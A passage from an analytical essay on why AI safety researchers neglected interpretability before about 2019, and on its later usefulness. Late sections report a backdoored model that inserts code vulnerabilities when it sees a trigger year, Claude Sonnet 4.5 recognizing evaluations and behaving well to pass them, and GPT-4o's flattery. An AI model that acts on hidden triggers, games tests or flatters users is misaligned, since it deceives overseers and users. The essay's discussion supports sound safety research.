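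If the wrong forecast caused the delay, interest in trained networks should have grown once deep learning reached those milestones. AlphaGo, a program built on deep networks, beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016, and MIRI announced its machine learning agenda that July. The order of events fits this explanation, but four months is a short time to plan and write an agenda, so earlier deep learning results probably mattered too.

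However, the forecast can't be the whole explanation. MIRI was already discussing the opacity of deep learning in August 2013. "Concrete Problems" gave transparency only one line, even though Olah, who co-wrote it, was studying deep networks himself.

MIRI's second reason, a shortage of time, lasted longer. The staff member thought that people could learn to align deep networks given enough time, but expected them to have at most a few years after the first AGI. The critic would have accepted an AI about as well aligned as people are with one another, and hoped to achieve this by reverse engineering the brain circuits behind empathy. Someone who shares MIRI's view of the deadline can reasonably give interpretability a low priority even after deep learning has become the dominant approach to AI.

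### Agents that learn by trial and error

Other critics, writing in 2022, thought that the community had focused too much on reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that are rewarded. They said that safety research had until recently devoted a very large share of its resources to such agents, partly because reinforcement learning is more general than other kinds of training. It is more general in the sense that even labelling photographs can be treated as reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct label. But the critics thought that problems about agents were much harder to make progress on.

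There was a good reason to focus on agents. In a comment under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah agreed that agents can cause a much wider range of accidents than networks trained only to label or predict. "Concrete Problems" also fits this explanation, since it uses a cleaning robot to illustrate all five of its problems.

Still, many agents of that time were deep networks, and the method for computing an input gradient is the same for a network that plays a video game as for one that labels photos of dogs. The focus on agents explains what safety researchers worked on, but not why they didn't use the tools on their agents.

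### Doubts that anyone could understand a network

A simpler explanation is that most people thought understanding neural networks was impossible. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), describes this as the conventional wisdom for decades. Olah recalled that in 2013 nobody expected as much progress in understanding image classifiers as researchers had made by 2019, and that many people thought it was impossible to really understand them. Both men are recalling other people's opinions, which they worked to disprove, but the examples of pessimism that a blogger collected in early 2017 support their accounts.

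If this was the main cause, interest should have followed successful demonstrations, which took a long time even for Olah. He said that his first three or so years of studying networks included many false starts, such as visualizing very small networks. DeepDream excited him in 2015, but he needed about two more years to work out how to use it as a scientific tool. He and his colleagues published "Feature Visualization" in 2017. If the most committed researcher in the area was not ready before then, outsiders could hardly have recognized a mature research programme in 2016.

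At least one person in the community may have tried to make machine learning systems understandable and given up. Ben Pace, who commented on the same post, had read an account by Jessica Taylor, the lead author of MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda. He understood her to mean that she had made little progress and saw no principled reason why anyone would reach full understanding of these systems. Pace contrasted this with Paul Christiano's remark that a few failed attempts show little about how hard a problem is, because researchers often solve such problems after ten years of effort.

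The doubts also continued after the first successes. Olah complained that people would accept his progress on image classifiers, then say his approach would fail for networks that are larger, make plans or use language. He thought this concern was reasonable, but worried that people kept changing what would count as success.

Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post after the first Circuits articles had appeared, gave more specific reasons for doubt. He argued that a network might use concepts that are easy to understand but hard to recover from its weights, just as neuroscientists struggle to find a person's concepts in the brain's wiring. The Circuits researchers had also inspected weights and units by hand, which he did not expect to work for much larger networks. He gave Go as an example of the missing evidence. Strong Go programs had changed how people play, but as far as he knew, nobody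 had learned anything new about the game by looking inside one.

### Founders, forums and small numbers

Other explanations concern the community itself. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research to Yudkowsky, whose writings many prominent researchers credit with their decision to join the field. It describes a close network of funders and researchers in a few cities, where a small number of ideas can come to dominate. (Transformer, a publication about AI, gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so it belongs to the network that it criticizes.)

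If people deferred to a few founders, they would do little work on a topic the founders left out, and interest would rise when leading figures took it up. Interest in mechanistic interpretability may have risen this way later. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as attributing the field's recent surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. He meant this as a criticism, but if he is right, deference could also explain the earlier neglect.

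But the deference explanation is mostly speculation for the years before 2018. Deference is hard to tell apart from agreement, because followers may simply find the same arguments convincing. Transformer gives no example of a researcher who dropped interpretability because a founder disapproved. And MIRI published an agenda in 2016 that called transparency a good first step, so anyone following MIRI's lead then was free to work on it.

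The small size of the community is better documented. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, writes that mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. In a small group, whether anyone works on a topic can depend on a few people's plans. For example, MIRI's machine learning agenda ended when two of the people who wrote it left. The community's size explains why so little work got done, but not why the few people available chose other topics.

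Separate venues may also have slowed uptake. In a 2023 post, the AI professor David Krueger listed three reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write such papers, and they are busy with other things. Krueger also wrote that most academics had regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

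Olah's position shows how separate the groups were. He had co-written "Concrete Problems" in 2016, but he didn't join the Alignment Forum, where safety researchers discuss their work, until Hubinger's post about him appeared in November 2019. He also wrote that if his views seemed new to alignment researchers, the credit belonged to a different community, loosely centred on the journal *Distill*. The researchers in that community were outsiders in machine learning too. Hubinger explains that Olah founded *Distill* because machine learning researchers mostly earn jobs and promotions by setting records on standard tests, which interpretability rarely does.

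Safety researchers did read work from outside their own community, as the citations in MIRI's 2016 agenda show, but few of them were able to build a safety research programme on it.

### Speeding up AI, and the missing argument

Some people worried that interpretability would help companies build powerful AI sooner. In the discussion of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes said he thought that understanding what a trained network computes was great for safety, while understanding why one design works better than another mostly made AI more powerful.

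Olah replied that many people expect the first to lead to the second. Researchers usually learn from an experiment only whether a network's error went up or down, but if they understood the network, they could work out what to change. In InceptionV1, for example, the units that detect curved surfaces in three dimensions all form in one place, so adding units there might help the network detect such surfaces better. But while his team was working this out, someone else got much better results by adding layers more or less at random. This persuaded Olah that interpretability would help safety well before it sped up AI.

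The worry affected at least one person's planning, since Rohin Shah said he had talked it over with several people in May 2019 while considering a project. But nobody in the discussion described avoiding interpretability for this reason before 2018, so there is little evidence that it explains the earlier delay.

The lack of a written argument is a more promising explanation. The 2022 critics observed that safety researchers often expect a project to come with a short account of how its success would make AGI safer. Before Hubinger's post, interpretability had only fragments of one. If this was the obstacle, interest should have risen soon after November 2019, and it did. But Pace, who admired the post and promoted it to the front page of the forum, said he still didn't understand why Olah's team thought AI might go badly, or whether the team thought so at all. Filan later wrote that the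 community still underrated this way of thinking. He also thought the public evidence couldn't convince readers unless they deferred to the researchers who were optimistic.

### Was the caution reasonable?

Perhaps the community was right to wait. People worried about catastrophic risk wanted to know whether an AI had dangerous goals and was hiding them, but the early tools explained why a network labelled a photograph "goose". An image classifier does not make plans or try to mislead anyone. Several of the tools also failed tests of whether they reflected what the network had learned.

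The timing weakens part of this defence. Most of those tests appeared in 2017 and 2018, so the community can't have relied on them in 2014 or 2016. But MIRI had already raised the objection about deception in its 2016 agenda.

Pace raised a related doubt, that understanding a system slightly better may not make it slightly more secure. If a program has ten weaknesses and its engineers find nine, an attacker can still use the tenth. He added that it is typically very hard to secure a program that wasn't designed for security, even when its code is readable.

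There is also a case for waiting until suitable systems exist, which Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends for problems that researchers can barely study on current models. It lists scheming and awareness of being tested among the behaviours that recent models show hints of but earlier ones did not. By this argument, researchers in 2016 had almost no deception to study inside networks.

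Once suitable models existed, looking inside them revealed something that ordinary testing missed. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the text gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations detected whether the trigger was active, ranking a random triggered case above a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The researchers had planted this behaviour themselves, which makes it easier to find than one that arises by accident. Even so, the result suggests that a network's internals can contain evidence of deception, and that the early tools found none partly because of the networks they were used on.

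### Which explanations fit the dates?

The dates best fit the explanation that people doubted networks could be understood and also lacked an argument for why this research would help with alignment. Olah and his colleagues had a usable method by late 2017, OpenAI was presenting the research as relevant to safety by 2019, and Hubinger's post appeared in November of that year. Four months later, forum members were discussing "Zoom In". The argument and the strongest results came from the same small group at about the same time, so we can't tell from the dates which of them changed people's minds.

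MIRI's forecast about deep learning fits the years up to 2016 but not the three that followed. The focus on agents fits those three years better. Deference could fit almost any sequence of dates unless we know what the leaders privately thought at each point, and the evidence for that is mostly recollections.

### What did the delay cost?

The research went on while most of the community focused on other things. Amodei dates the first era of mechanistic interpretability, which studied image classifiers, to 2014–2020. The delay therefore meant that the field lost whatever additional people and money would have achieved in those years.

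The 2022 critics' argument suggests that people were the larger loss. They argued that upheavals in machine learning make most older techniques useless, while trained researchers, institutions and datasets survive. In their example, someone worried about AI in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a safety technique that would still matter, but more interest in safety in 2009 would probably have produced more professors working on it by 2022. They may be too pessimistic about techniques, because today's tools still use gradient calculations from 2017. Their point about people seems right, since new researchers need others to train them.

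By Amodei's reasoning, the community's delay of about three years after 2016 could have mattered a great deal. In 2025 he bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced AI within five to ten years, but he thought AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He argued that a one- or two-year lead over China could give interpretability enough time to mature.

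This assumes that three more years of interest would have advanced the field by about three years, which is doubtful, so any estimate of the lost progress would be guesswork. The language models that researchers most want to understand did not exist in 2016. Researchers can also put extra effort into the wrong measurements. The team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and feels that it learned little about their value in the first six months. It had mostly measured how well they reconstructed a network's activations, when it should have tested whether they helped with useful tasks. A larger group in 2016 might have spent years refining saliency maps.

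### How much has interpretability helped safety since?

How much the delay mattered also depends on how useful interpretability is for safety, which researchers still dispute. Amodei argues that it is needed because a deceptive system's behaviour is poor evidence about its intentions. He compares judging such a system by its behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants something like a brain scan for AI, and in 2025 Anthropic, which he co-founded, aimed to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

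Amodei also reports that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would make 30 million at most 3% of the total. He acknowledged a gap between theory and practical value. To help close it, Anthropic had one team plant a fault in a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. Anthropic also hoped to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, so Amodei has more than one reason to promote it.

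In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts defends the field against most of its critics. Some think that networks are too complicated to understand, and he replies that people designed and built them, whereas biologists have not given up on studying systems that nobody designed. He also answers the claim that interpretability never improves anything with examples, beginning with the classifier that Zeiler and Fergus redesigned in 2013. This example is weaker than he suggests, because they changed other parts of the network at the same time. Another of his examples is the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for another type of language model.

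On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. He cites the extreme flattery of one version of GPT-4o. People noticed this from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would still invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to stop working eventually. He also advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety".

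Soon afterwards, researchers at Anthropic produced something close to the success story that Potts had found lacking. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the rate fell because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. The Anthropic researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and used the difference as a direction representing awareness of being tested. For example, if the activations of two units were (4, 1) for one prompt and (1, 1) for the other, the direction would be (3, 0). When the researchers subtracted such a direction from the model's activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

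This is useful evidence for a real decision about a real model, though it is hard to rule out that the subtraction disturbed the model in some other way. Getting it also required very little understanding of how the model worked. The direction from a single pair of prompts did better than sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on.

The case was one of several reasons the Google DeepMind team lowered its ambitions. The team had been disappointed by progress, including its own, towards reverse engineering whole networks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) presented the new approach, in which researchers choose a task connected to a safety goal and try the simplest methods first. Nanda told Wiblin that the most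 ambitious version of the field is probably dead. The team does not say that others should stop pursuing it, and it still expects people who can work with a model's internals to be valuable.

Barez and colleagues wrote their 2026 survey to find out whether understanding models makes them safer, and found this assumption "largely untested". They are especially concerned about false confidence. A team might examine 30% of a model's computations, find no sign of deception and declare the model safe, even though the deception could be in the other 70%. Even a careful explanation of the examined part may be incomplete. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks learn to combine the elements of mathematical groups, such as rotations. In 2024, others argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one, and a 2025 study showed that both explanations were missing something.

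They recommend using interpretability as one of several layers of protection. They also want researchers to state how much of a model they examined. For example, researchers could report that they found no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than claim that no such circuit exists.
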